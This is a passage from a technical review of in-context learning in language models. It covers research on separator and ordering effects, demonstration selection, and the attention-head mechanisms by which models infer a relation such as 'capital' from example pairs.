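The character between two demonstrations has nothing to do with capitals or currencies, yet it can change accuracy a great deal. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters between the examples in a prompt and left everything else alone. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects:

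| Model | Accuracy with the best separator | Accuracy with the worst separator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (new line) | 33.7% (&) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) |

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust to the choice of separator. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29 for the smaller one. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, however, the gap was 2.6 points for the larger Llama and 5.8 for the smaller one, and gaps across the four open models ranged from about 2 to 10 points.

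Adding a line before the examples that named the separator raised average accuracy across all the separators from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, and from 29.9% to 57.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from failing to tell where one example ends and the next begins. Su and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of keys and values to look up. Attention scores for the relevant key were 25% higher when the entries were separated by a new line rather than a space. This correlation does not establish that attention caused the better answers.

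The task is clear in most MMLU questions, so these results reflect how well a model reads the prompt more than how it chooses between relations. A model could still lose evidence about the relation by misreading the boundaries between demonstrations, for example by pairing Tokyo with France in "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris".

Other fixed parts of a template, such as the arrow, also matter. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, with few exceptions, deleting template tokens from the demonstrations hurt performance more than the other deletions it tested. It also found that information passes from the content words to the template tokens and makes them more useful for the task. Besides marking a boundary, an arrow or a line break may therefore be where the model collects information from the preceding text.

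In theoretical work, a separator has the job of keeping the demonstrations apart. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, assume that a delimiter almost resets the history, so that the text after it is nearly as probable as if the text before it were absent. In symbols, for a task θ, earlier text h, a delimiter d, later text s and a next token t,

| log q(t | h, d, s, θ) − log q(t | s, θ) | ≤ φ

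If φ is zero, the demonstrations are independent once the task is fixed, as in the worked example with odds. Their own example is "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise". Examples such as "Isaac Newton was mathematician", separated by semicolons, make "profession" the likely task. Under this and several other assumptions, they bound the error after m demonstrations by

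E + rφ + (e^(2nφ) · c · ε)^m · A(x)

Here E is the error left over from training, r is the length of the answer in tokens, n is the maximum length of a text, and c is the largest ratio between the priors of two tasks. The ambiguity of the query alone, A(x), is one minus the posterior probability of its most likely task. The quantity ε grows with the ambiguity of the most ambiguous demonstration. If the bracketed expression is below one, the last term shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

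For a maximum length of 1,000 tokens and φ = 0.01, the factor e^(2nφ) is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the bound is useful only if the reset is almost perfect or every demonstration is almost unambiguous. A single demonstration like France → Paris can also make the bound useless, even though it would not harm an ideal Bayesian predictor. The theorem describes what good delimiters would achieve, and the results of Su and colleagues suggest that many real delimiters do not achieve this.

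### The order of the demonstrations

The order of demonstrations affects pretrained language models as well as the small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which reordering alone moved accuracy by about 15 points in either direction. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues in which long-context models became much less sensitive to order when given hundreds of demonstrations.

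Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the effect of demonstration order inside three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts pair sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant events. They measured the margin, the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Reordering the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but on half of the prompts it moved the margin by more than one nat, a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. A shift of that size can easily reverse an answer, since Qwen3-4B's average margin was only 0.68 nats on prompts with twelve demonstrations.

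The average is balanced because two biases offset each other. The attention heads that fetch labels are biased toward recent demonstrations, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first and the last. Another 24 heads suppress whichever label appeared most recently. When Gao and Gao disabled those 24, the average margin rose by 1.39 nats, but the model became biased toward the last label in the prompt.

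In these prompts, the possible answers are the labels. But in the Kenya prompt, "Nairobi" has not appeared, so a preference for the latest answer cannot favour it. The model could still give the latest demonstration more weight when inferring the relation, but these experiments do not test that.

### More demonstrations or better ones

The models that Gao and Gao studied retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per label, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Much of the early gain depended on repetition somewhere in the prompt, since a label that appeared only once could be retrieved as long as other labels appeared twice. A list of countries and their capitals normally repeats no answer, so these figures are a poor guide to how many countries a prompt needs. Min and colleagues used labels from tasks the models largely knew and found little improvement beyond eight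 demonstrations.

Selection should depend on how many demonstrations distinguish the candidate relations. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* with two relations, one from a country to a sport and the other from a company to a person such as its founder.

For each relation they made a pool of ten ambiguous pairs and a pool of ten identifying ones. In the sports task, an identifying pair used a distinctive national or traditional sport, while an ambiguous pair used a sport that could be linked to the country in several ways. Each prompt drew two, four or eight pairs from one pool, and the test questions were the same for both. The models were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs of 100 prompts:

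| Relation | Demonstrations | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| Sport | 4 | 15.1 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| Sport | 8 | 16.4 | 55.9 | 20.2 | 60.2 |
| Person | 2 | 73.5 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 94.0 |
| Person | 4 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 93.1 |
| Person | 8 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 64.8 | 84.5 |

Both models did better with identifying pairs than with ambiguous ones in every comparison. In the sports task, both did better with two identifying pairs than with eight ambiguous ones. The gap between the two kinds of pairs widened with more demonstrations, as expected if each identifying pair adds evidence. In the person task, the gap stayed at about 17 to 23 points, and the larger model did worse with eight pairs than with two, whichever pool the pairs came from, which the theory does not predict.

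The pools contain different facts, and each has only ten pairs. Pairs with traditional sports may also show the model what kind of sport to answer with, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to ruling out rival relations.

A second experiment by Tong and colleagues avoids this problem with arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers wrap around after 16. The candidate tasks are addition, which is the correct one, subtraction and multiplication. The input (0, 0) is ambiguous because it gives 0 under all three. Identifying inputs give a different answer under each task, and each identifying demonstration contributes about 5.4 nats of evidence on average. The researchers trained five small transformers on this family of tasks and varied the share of identifying demonstrations in the prompt. With eight demonstrations, the average error was 0.452 when a quarter of them were identifying and 0.063 when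 all were. With 64 demonstrations, the errors fell to 0.048 and 0.003.

Error was higher when prompts also contained ambiguous demonstrations. Prompts with four demonstrations, all identifying, gave an error of 0.183, while prompts with sixteen, of which an average of about four were identifying, gave 0.287. Some of the difference is due to chance, because some of the longer prompts contained fewer than four identifying demonstrations. The trained models may also have had trouble picking out the identifying demonstrations, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor would ignore the ambiguous ones.

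### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

An instruction such as "Name the capital" can identify the task before any demonstration. Tong and colleagues study what happens when the instruction is misleading or meaningless to the model. They call an instruction supported if training ever paired it with the intended task, and unsupported otherwise. Even a common word can be unsupported. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", but a model trained on a lot of programming text may associate it with "undo".

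They also distinguish instructions by where they appear:

| Placement | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once | "Classify ticket priority." | "revert", meaning "reply" |
| The same in every demonstration | "task: sentiment" | a private label, "operation: Atlas" |
| Different in each demonstration | "sentiment", "tone" | private labels such as "triage_acme" and "route_7G" |

Their seventh format is a familiar instruction with occasional typos, such as "sentimnet".

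Whether an unfamiliar instruction does lasting damage depends on how many independent pieces of evidence it adds. For a shared instruction i, the log odds of the intended relation r over a rival r′ are

log prior odds + log [p(i | r) / p(i | r′)] + evidence from the demonstrations

The middle term, for the instruction, appears only once even if the same instruction is repeated before every demonstration, because the copies are not independent evidence. The last term, for the demonstrations, keeps growing as more are added. If each demonstration has its own instruction, the middle term becomes a sum that can grow just as fast.

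The invented numbers from the capital example illustrate the difference. "Largest city" started ahead by 4:1, or about 1.4 nats, and each demonstration favoured "capital" by 0.86 nats on average. If a strange shared instruction favours "largest city" by another 3 nats, "capital" has 4.4 nats to make up, which takes about five demonstrations. Suppose instead that every demonstration has its own strange instruction. If each instruction reduces the gain for "capital" by 0.5 nats, "capital" still gains 0.36 nats per demonstration and draws level after about four. If each reduces it by 1 nat, "capital" falls another 0.14 nats behind with every demonstration.

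The formula breaks down if the instruction has probability exactly zero under the intended relation, since no amount of evidence could then raise that relation's probability above zero. Tong and colleagues deal with this by extending the instruction's log-likelihood ratio smoothly through the space of token vectors, from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, and assuming that the result is finite. The ideal predictor's error then falls as e^(−αN) with N demonstrations, where α depends on the rival relation that is hardest to distinguish from the intended one. A real model has an additional error, which need not shrink. The theorem therefore partly assumes that the penalty for an unfamiliar instruction is fixed, and this needs testing in actual models.

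They tested it on Qwen3-235B with three-digit addition problems and 1 to 50 demonstrations. In one condition, every demonstration used × in place of + but still gave the sum. In another, each demonstration used ×, / or − at random. They tracked how much the log probability of each correct digit changed as they added demonstrations. With × throughout, the changes were large at first and then shrank. With varying symbols, the changes remained irregular, with large spikes even after many demonstrations. These results fit the theory, but all the prompts asked for the same answer, and nobody outside Alibaba can check how often × stood for addition in Qwen's training text.

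Another experiment tested whether a transformer can learn to discount copied instructions. Tong and colleagues trained small models on prompts whose demonstrations were all ambiguous, so that only the instructions distinguished the tasks. When training had included both copied and independent instructions, the models' predictions shifted with the number of distinct instructions but did not detectably depend on the number of copies. The shift was in the right direction but was only about 0.0003 nats per distinct instruction, whereas exact Bayes' rule, applied to the experiment's likelihoods, gives a shift of about 2.6 nats. The models had hardly learned to use the instructions as evidence, so the test gives the theory little support.

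### Choosing demonstrations by their evidence

If demonstrations work by signalling a task, it should be possible to score them by how strongly they signal it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a two-stage method in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*.

The first stage adds a few new tokens to a small model's vocabulary for each of several tasks. It trains only the vectors of these tokens, so that putting a task's tokens before an input makes the correct answer as probable as possible. The trained tokens then represent the latent task. The second stage scores each candidate demonstration by how probable the model finds the task's tokens as a continuation of it, relative to the tokens of the other tasks. The demonstrations with the highest scores go into the prompt.

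The score approximates p(r | s, a), the posterior after a single demonstration. If "capital" and "largest city" start out equally likely, France → Paris scores 0.5. With the likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.01 used earlier, Australia → Canberra scores 0.99. The method would therefore choose Australia → Canberra, but only if "largest city" is among the tasks with trained tokens. If the only alternatives were "currency" and "language", France → Paris would score about as well.

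Wang and colleagues used a model with under a billion parameters to choose demonstrations, then reused them in models with up to 175 billion. Averaged over eight GPT models and eight text classification datasets, these demonstrations gave significantly better accuracy than the baselines. Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer between models to similar training data. They also report that the order of the chosen demonstrations did not matter. This need not conflict with Gao and Gao's findings, since reordering can change individual answers without changing average accuracy.

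To justify scoring the demonstrations one at a time, Wang and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are independent and that all tasks are equally likely beforehand. The posterior after k demonstrations is then the product of their separate scores, rescaled to sum to 1 over the candidate tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring demonstrations does not always give the best set, because the rescaling depends on which other tasks each demonstration rules out. Suppose the intended task is "capital" and the other candidates are "largest city" and "seat of government". Australia → Canberra and Brazil → Brasília each fit "capital" and "seat of government", while Netherlands → Amsterdam fits "capital" and "largest city". All three score about 0.5, but Canberra with Brasília leaves two possible relations, and Canberra with Amsterdam leaves only "capital". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some demonstrations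 work better together than alone, but searching through all the combinations would have taken too much computation.

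## Selecting a relation from the kind of answer shown

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with the answers "Tokyo" and "Paris", then asks about Kenya. Either answer is enough to rule out "currency" as the relation, whichever country it appears next to. On the simplest account of task selection, a model therefore does not need to use information about which country goes with which answer. The answers in the demonstrations make other answers of the same kind more probable, the query makes facts about Kenya more probable, and both effects raise the probability of "Nairobi".

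In the Bayesian formula, such a model uses the type of each answer as evidence and ignores whether the answer matches its subject. That would explain why Min and colleagues found that random answers from the right set often do little harm. But a model can only distinguish relations this way if their answers differ in type, so it could not distinguish language from demonym, which share many answers.

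### A model with no word order

Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, showed how little machinery this kind of selection needs. They used continuous bag of words (CBOW), a language model that predates transformers. CBOW predicts a missing word from the other words in its sentence, which it treats as an unordered collection. It has no attention and no information about position. Every word w has two vectors: u_w for when it is the word to predict, and v_w for when it is part of the context. Given context words x₁, …, xₘ, the probability that the missing word is k is

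p(k | x₁, …, xₘ) ∝ exp(u_k · (v_x₁ + … + v_xₘ) / m)

Training adjusts the vectors so that words from the same sentences score highly together. Because the exponent is a sum, each word in the prompt contributes separately to the score of each candidate.

Without its arrows, the Kenya prompt is a bag of five words: Japan, Tokyo, France, Paris and Kenya. Suppose countries appear as often with their currencies as with their capitals. Then all three countries support "Nairobi" and "shilling" equally, and the comparison depends only on Tokyo and Paris. "Nairobi" beats "shilling" if a capital scores higher than a currency next to another country's capital.

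Wibisono and Wang proved that this happens when each training sentence contains either two country–capital pairs or two country–currency pairs, plus random filler words. Tokyo therefore appears in sentences with Nairobi but never with the shilling. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error, which let them solve for all the word similarities exactly. The trained model ranks the query's capital above its currency after capital demonstrations, and the reverse after currency demonstrations. The theorem compares only these two answers, so it doesn't rule out a filler word ranking above both.

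A bag of words also has no last word, so nothing marks Kenya as the query. The proof for a simpler corpus, with capitals as the only relation, shows how the model still finds the right answer. It ranks "Nairobi" above "Tokyo" because "Tokyo" is already in the prompt, and no training sentence contains the same word twice. In effect, the query is the country whose capital is missing. A model trained this way would presumably be biased against completing "Germany → euro, France →" with "euro", the correct answer, because it is already in the prompt.

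Adding demonstrations can also hurt CBOW. With K country–capital pairs, L filler words and one pair in each sentence of S words, the squared-error model completes a prompt of n demonstrations correctly if and only if

2n + 1 < KL(S − 1)³ / [(K + L)(S − 2)²(S − 1) + K(S − 2)(S − 1)² − 2(S − 2)⁴]

For K = 10, L = 20 and S = 8, the right side is about 8.7, which allows three demonstrations but not four. Beyond that limit, the model predicts a filler word instead of the correct answer. In simulations, accuracy was perfect with two demonstrations and zero with four. Wibisono and Wang point out that large transformers, by contrast, generally improve with more demonstrations.

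### When co-occurrence is not enough

CBOW can be unable to select between relations even when its training corpus contains every fact. Wibisono and Wang trained it, this time with cross-entropy, on sentences about ten countries, each with a capital and a currency, and tested it with three demonstrations. They varied how many pairs a sentence could contain and whether some filler words were more common with one relation than with the other. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on capital prompts, then on currency prompts.

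| Pairs per sentence | Filler words | Vectors of length 10 | Vectors of length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | Same for both relations | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.50 |
| None or one | Some four times likelier with one relation | 0.69, 0.68 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| None or one | Some found with only one relation | 0.94, 0.93 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Two in some sentences, fewer in others | Any of the above | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

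In the top row, the model gives the capital about half the time, whatever the demonstrations show. It has learned that Nairobi and the shilling both go with Kenya, but no sentence has connected Nairobi with Tokyo. Filler words can connect the two cities indirectly. If Tokyo and Nairobi both tend to appear near "mayor" and the shilling does not, the two capitals end up with similar vectors even though they never appear in the same sentence.

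Accuracy was close to zero both when every sentence contained exactly one pair and when every sentence contained exactly two. The theorem covers the two-pair case, so the proof does not translate into good accuracy under the loss that language models actually use. Wibisono and Wang consider this an artefact of the loss function, and add that real text is unlikely to have a related pair in every sentence.

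Selection was easier when the relations had different subjects as well as different answers, such as countries with capitals and companies with chief executives. In that case, the query itself identifies the relation. When each sentence had at most one pair and both relations used the same filler words, accuracy was 1.00 with short vectors and about 0.82 with long ones.

For transformers, the position of the words in training text matters too. Wibisono and Wang wrote a small English corpus that paired ten countries with their capitals and with their three-letter Olympic codes. The codes always came directly after the country, while the capitals could appear anywhere in the sentence. They trained CBOW and a five-layer transformer on this corpus, with the following accuracies:

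| Model and relation | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW, capital | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| CBOW, code | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Transformer, capital | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Transformer, code | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

CBOW's results show that the corpus contained enough information to select either relation, but the transformer did well only on the relation whose layout in the corpus matched the prompt. Even its perfect score on codes with one demonstration is weak evidence of selection, since a model that always followed a country with its code would get the same score.

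The most extreme case is a corpus in which each sentence starts with a country, continues with four filler words and ends with the country's capital. Wibisono and Wang proved that any model that uses word position and fits this text as well as possible will fail when prompted with demonstrations. Given "Japan Tokyo France Paris Kenya", the model answers "Tokyo" instead of "Nairobi", because the sixth word in training was always the capital of the country in first place. With fewer demonstrations, it predicts a filler word.

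The proof by Wibisono and Wang shows that success on capital and currency prompts is not, by itself, evidence that a model has used the pairing or inferred a rule. They caution that it does not imply that transformers learn in context through co-occurrence.

### Knowing the facts without being able to select among them

Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar gap in a transformer between learning facts and selecting a relation. Their two-layer model learned eight types of fact about 256 artificial subjects but almost always failed when prompted with only subject–attribute pairs.

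The structure of their pretraining text helps explain why. Each sequence is about one subject, like a short encyclopedia entry, and gives up to five of its attributes. Each attribute type has its own probabilities for which filler token follows which, so the order of the filler before an attribute reveals its type. During training, the model learned to use this cue to predict attributes of the right type before it learned each subject's exact attributes.

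If the subjects were countries, a sequence about Japan could contain Tokyo, the yen and Japanese, but never Paris, so two different capitals would never appear together. The filler linked capitals to one another indirectly, but the model did not need that link because the filler just before an attribute always indicated its type. Pretraining therefore did not reward inferring the type from earlier answers.

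Finetuning on bare pairs provided that reward because all the attributes in a list were of the same type. It took 2,000 training steps, while pretraining took 20,000. The model was more accurate on subjects left out of finetuning when finetuning included more subjects.

Another experiment bears on whether the format alone caused the initial failure. Vasudeva and colleagues finetuned the model on lists that kept between one and five filler tokens before each attribute, too few to reveal the type reliably. The model still learned to complete bare pairs, the test format, for held-out subjects, even though neither stage of training had included bare pairs. It needed about as many finetuning subjects as before. Varying the length of the filler may have helped by keeping the model from expecting the attribute at a fixed distance from the subject.

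Vasudeva and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li on artificial biographies. In that work too, a model pretrained on the biographies could not answer questions about them, and finetuning on questions about some of the people helped it answer questions about the rest. But those questions named the relation, as in "What is the person's city of birth?". With bare pairs, the model has to infer the relation as well as retrieve the fact.

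### Two heads whose outputs add up

Vasudeva and colleagues built a simpler model by hand to explain how the ability could arise. It has one attention layer and no MLP. Each word has its own coordinate, so no two words are similar to begin with. An explicit relation token, such as "capital", replaces the filler patterns.

Two heads produce the answer. When the prompt contains only pairs, the relation head attends to the answers in the demonstrations and adds 1 to the score of every answer of the same type. The subject head attends to the query. In effect, it adds 1 to each of the query subject's own answers and subtracts 1 from all answers. The total for an answer a is

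score(a) = [a has the type shown] + [a belongs to the query's subject] − 1

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the only subjects are France and Japan and the only relations are capital and currency. With France as the query, the scores are:

| Answer | Subject head | Relation head after "Japan → Tokyo" | Total | Relation head after "Japan → yen" | Total |
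|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| euro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| yen | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The subject head's output is the same in both prompts. Only the relation head's output changes, and this change moves the highest score from Paris to the euro. After a capital demonstration, neither head could pick out Paris by itself, because Tokyo also has the right type and the euro also has the right subject. Tokyo has the wrong subject and the euro has the wrong type, so they tie at 0.

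The relation head averages over the answers it attends to, so ten capitals give the same scores as one. It also ignores the subjects in the demonstrations, so "Japan → Paris, France →" would produce the same totals as the correct demonstration. The construction therefore implements selection by kind of answer exactly, and it uses attention to find the query, which CBOW cannot do directly.

Vasudeva and colleagues then trained a one-layer attention model with three heads, to see whether it would arrive at the same solution. One head came to attend to the subject and another to the relation token. After finetuning, the second of these attended to the answers in the prompt instead. The outputs of both heads closely matched those of the construction. (The remaining head predicts the filler.)

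Training from a different random starting point may produce a subject head that raises the subject's answers instead of lowering those of other subjects. In the example, this would add 1 to all four totals and leave their order unchanged.

### What finetuning changes

One part of an attention head determines which positions it reads, and the other determines what it writes, given what it has read. In the construction, the writing part of the subject head stores the facts, such as the links from France to Paris and the euro, and finetuning can leave that part unchanged.

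Before finetuning, the relation head attends to relation tokens, so it contributes nothing when the prompt is a list of bare pairs. The subject head attends to every subject, because each pretraining example had only one. Given "Japan → Tokyo, France →", it divides its attention equally between Japan and France. Japan lowers the scores of Paris and the euro by ½, and France lowers those of Tokyo and the yen by ½. All four answers end up at −½ and every other word stays at 0, so the model ranks the answers below unrelated words even though its weights store the facts about both countries.

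Finetuning has to make three changes. The subject head must attend only to the last subject, which it can do by using position. The relation head must learn to attend to answers, and to raise the score of every capital when it attends to Tokyo. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent starting from the pretrained construction reaches perfect accuracy on all subjects after one update to where the subject head attends, one to what the relation head writes and two to where the relation head attends.

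The relation head needs two updates to its attention because the first has no effect. At that point, attending to an answer does not improve the head's output. Once the head has learned to connect capitals with one another, attending to Tokyo reduces the error, so the next update strengthens that attention.

The theorem assumes a large number of subjects and holds the subject head's stored facts fixed, so it shows that those facts do not need to change, but not that they stay the same in practice. In the trained model, the subject head's links between subjects and attributes changed little during finetuning, while the relation head's weights changed a great deal. This suggests that finetuning gave the model a new way to reach facts it already had.

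The construction requires finetuning to include every answer, though not every subject, because the relation head can raise only answers it has learned to connect. Many countries share a currency such as the euro, so it is likely to appear in finetuning even when some of them are held out. But a capital such as Nairobi belongs only to Kenya, so holding out Kenya also holds out Nairobi. After "Japan → Tokyo", the relation head would then add 1 to Tokyo and Paris but nothing to Nairobi. With Kenya as the query, Nairobi, the shilling, Tokyo and Paris would tie at 0.

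The simulations are consistent with this. When the number of finetuning subjects was fixed at 32 or 64, accuracy on held-out subjects rose as the finetuning subjects covered more attributes. In the main two-layer experiment, seven of the eight attribute types had only 32 possible values, so half of the subjects would cover nearly all of those values.

How a model stores facts during pretraining also affects how well it learns to select a relation. When Vasudeva and colleagues pretrained the one-layer model on 2,048 subjects instead of 256, its heads matched the construction poorly, and finetuning on 32 subjects generalized less well to the others. Both models had perfect recall when the relation was stated, so accuracy on direct questions does not predict how easily a model can learn to select among the same facts.

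### When answers share a direction

The problem with Nairobi arises because the construction treats all words as unrelated. In a trained language model, capitals tend to have similar vectors, so a head that raises a direction common to capitals will also raise capitals that have never appeared in a list.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, build this similarity into their theory. Leaving out noise and irrelevant meanings, they represent a country x and its capital y as

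x = 0.1a ± b, and y = a ± b

where a is a component that all capitals share and b distinguishes one country from another. (The sign in front of b is the same for a country and its capital.) Adding a to the country therefore gives approximately the capital. Bu and colleagues show a similar pattern in the internal vectors of GPT-2 medium, where capitals have much more of the shared component than countries do.

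Bu and colleagues reach a different conclusion about training. In their theory, a transformer trained only on questions and answers that state the relation can also complete lists of bare pairs, with an error as small as desired. The conclusions differ because the two theories represent a relation differently. Bu and colleagues assume that the cue in the question contains the component a, which the answer also contains, so a model that has learned to extract a from the question can also extract it from "Tokyo" in a demonstration. In the theory of Vasudeva and colleagues, the token "capital" and the word "Tokyo" have nothing in common at first, so the model has to learn the connection separately.

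Bu and colleagues also prove that training on bare pairs alone fails in their setting, because the model memorises details of particular words instead of learning a. This is consistent with the success of finetuning on such pairs, since the finetuned model had already learned the facts in pretraining. The theory is highly simplified, with only two values of b for each relation, and Bu and colleagues do not offer it as a general explanation of factual recall. But it shows that the near-zero accuracy after pretraining is not inevitable, and that a model may avoid it if a relation's name and its answers already have similar representations.

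### Models trained on real text

Heads like these exist in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied the open model Pythia-2.8B on prompts such as "Germany has capital city". For each attention head, they calculated how much its output raised the scores of particular answers, and how much of that effect came from the subject's words and from the relation's.

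Relation heads raised the scores of many capitals, and the country in the prompt made little difference to which ones. Subject heads raised the scores of facts about the subject, even irrelevant ones. One of them raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt was about his country. Other heads did both, and MLPs also raised the scores of answers of the right type. The correct answer scored highest because several of these components raised its score, as in the France example. The subject heads resemble the version of the construction that raises the subject's own answers.

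These prompts state the relation in words, so they do not show that relation heads can infer it from demonstrations. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) come closer to testing this in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They studied six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters on classification tasks, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. They used the heads' outputs to identify two kinds, those that promoted the set of possible labels as a whole and those that favoured the correct label over the others. The first kind attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, while the second attended mainly to the query.

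In Llama 3 8B, disabling the top 3% of the attention heads that promote the label set reduced the share of answers belonging to that set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of the heads that favour the correct label lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of answers within the set by only about 10%. This suggests that the model uses partly separate components to restrict its answer to the label set and to choose the correct label within it.

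The labels in these classification tasks appear in the prompt, whereas "Nairobi" does not. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found that disabling induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, hurt performance almost as much as disabling the heads that promote the label set. The two groups of heads also overlap considerably. Yin and Steinhardt used prompts that never contained the answer. When they disabled induction heads but left the task-encoding heads intact, performance changed little in the larger models. Evidence from classification may therefore overstate the role of copying in country prompts.

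Patterns in ordinary text may have the same effect as a separate finetuning stage. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tested this by removing parallel structures, meaning phrases in the same context that follow a similar pattern, from real training text. In-context learning became significantly worse, and parallel structures mattered more than repeated word sequences or long-range dependencies. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly simple tasks, and did not train models from scratch. Still, they suggest that text such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and Paris is the capital of France" teaches models some of what finetuning taught them in the artificial world. The failure after pretraining therefore probably applies to training text that describes one subject at a time, and not necessarily to web-trained models.

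Wibisono and Wang gave Llama 2 lists of six countries with their capitals, followed by a seventh country. When the seventh country's capital was also its largest city, the model was right 96% of the time, which is strong evidence that it could select a suitable relation from the pairs alone. When the capital was not the largest city, accuracy fell to 58%. For US states, the corresponding figures were 84% and 69%.

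Every country prompt included three countries whose capital is not their largest city, so the demonstrations ruled out "largest city". Some of the errors may be failures of recall, since smaller cities appear less often in text. But a model that used only the kind of answer would have no basis for choosing Ankara over Istanbul, because both are cities in Turkey.

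## Selecting a relation when the answers overlap

"Born in" and "works in" both give cities, so a model cannot choose between them by the kind of answer shown. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, illustrate the problem with three people:

| Person | Born in | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
| Alice | New York | Boston |
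| Bob | Chicago | San Francisco |

The right answer to "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob →" is Chicago. Swapping the first two cities gives "Jack → New York, Alice → Boston, Bob →", and the right answer becomes San Francisco. Both prompts contain the same words, so a model that adds up a separate contribution from each word, as CBOW does, makes the same prediction for both. The two-head construction of Vasudeva and colleagues, which comes from a setting where no two relations share an answer, also makes the same prediction for both.

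As with "language" and "demonym", a model can tell these relations apart only by using each subject together with its answer.

### Three phases of training

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) followed a small transformer as it learned to do this. They used three tasks that share the same 32 labels, and each task randomly assigns one label to each of 64 classes of item. A prompt shows four labelled items from one task and then an unlabelled query. The tasks stay fixed during training, so the model can store them in its weights and only has to infer which one a prompt follows. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that outputs a label.

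Accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention pattern changed at each one:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself | Query only |
| 2 | About 75% | The query attends to the labels | The query attends to itself | Query and labels |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | The query attends to the labels | Whole pairs |

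In phase 1, the model does not use the demonstrations. The query's label differs across most of the three tasks, so picking the label from one task gives an accuracy of about one third.

In phase 3, the first layer copies information about each item into the position of its label, so the vector there represents the whole pair. The second layer then combines the vectors for all four pairs, which lets the model work out the task even if the query's label never appeared in the demonstrations. An induction head uses the same first step but then copies from a single match.

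To test whether these attention patterns produce the accuracy seen in each phase, Minegishi and colleagues trained versions of the model that were each restricted to one phase's pattern. Each version levelled off at the accuracy of its phase, and the one restricted to the third pattern reached 100% without levelling off earlier.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar split between layers in a model trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. In one of the circuits it identifies, the first layer fetches the previous state at each position, and the second pools the results into a vector that represents the chain. A state and the one that follows it correspond to an item and its label.

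### What the answers alone can rule out

The labels alone help in phase 2 even though all the tasks use the same ones. Minegishi and colleagues explain why for a simpler case with two tasks, K classes and K labels. Within each task, every class has its own label. No class has the same label in both tasks, and no class appears twice in a prompt.

The query then has two possible labels: the right one and the rival that the other task would give. The right label cannot appear in the demonstrations, because under the current task it belongs only to the query's class. The rival can appear, because under the current task it belongs to one of the other K − 1 classes. The prompt shows four of those classes, so the rival appears with probability

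p = 4 / (K − 1)

If the rival appears, the model can rule it out and answer correctly. If it does not, the model has to guess between two labels. The accuracy is therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

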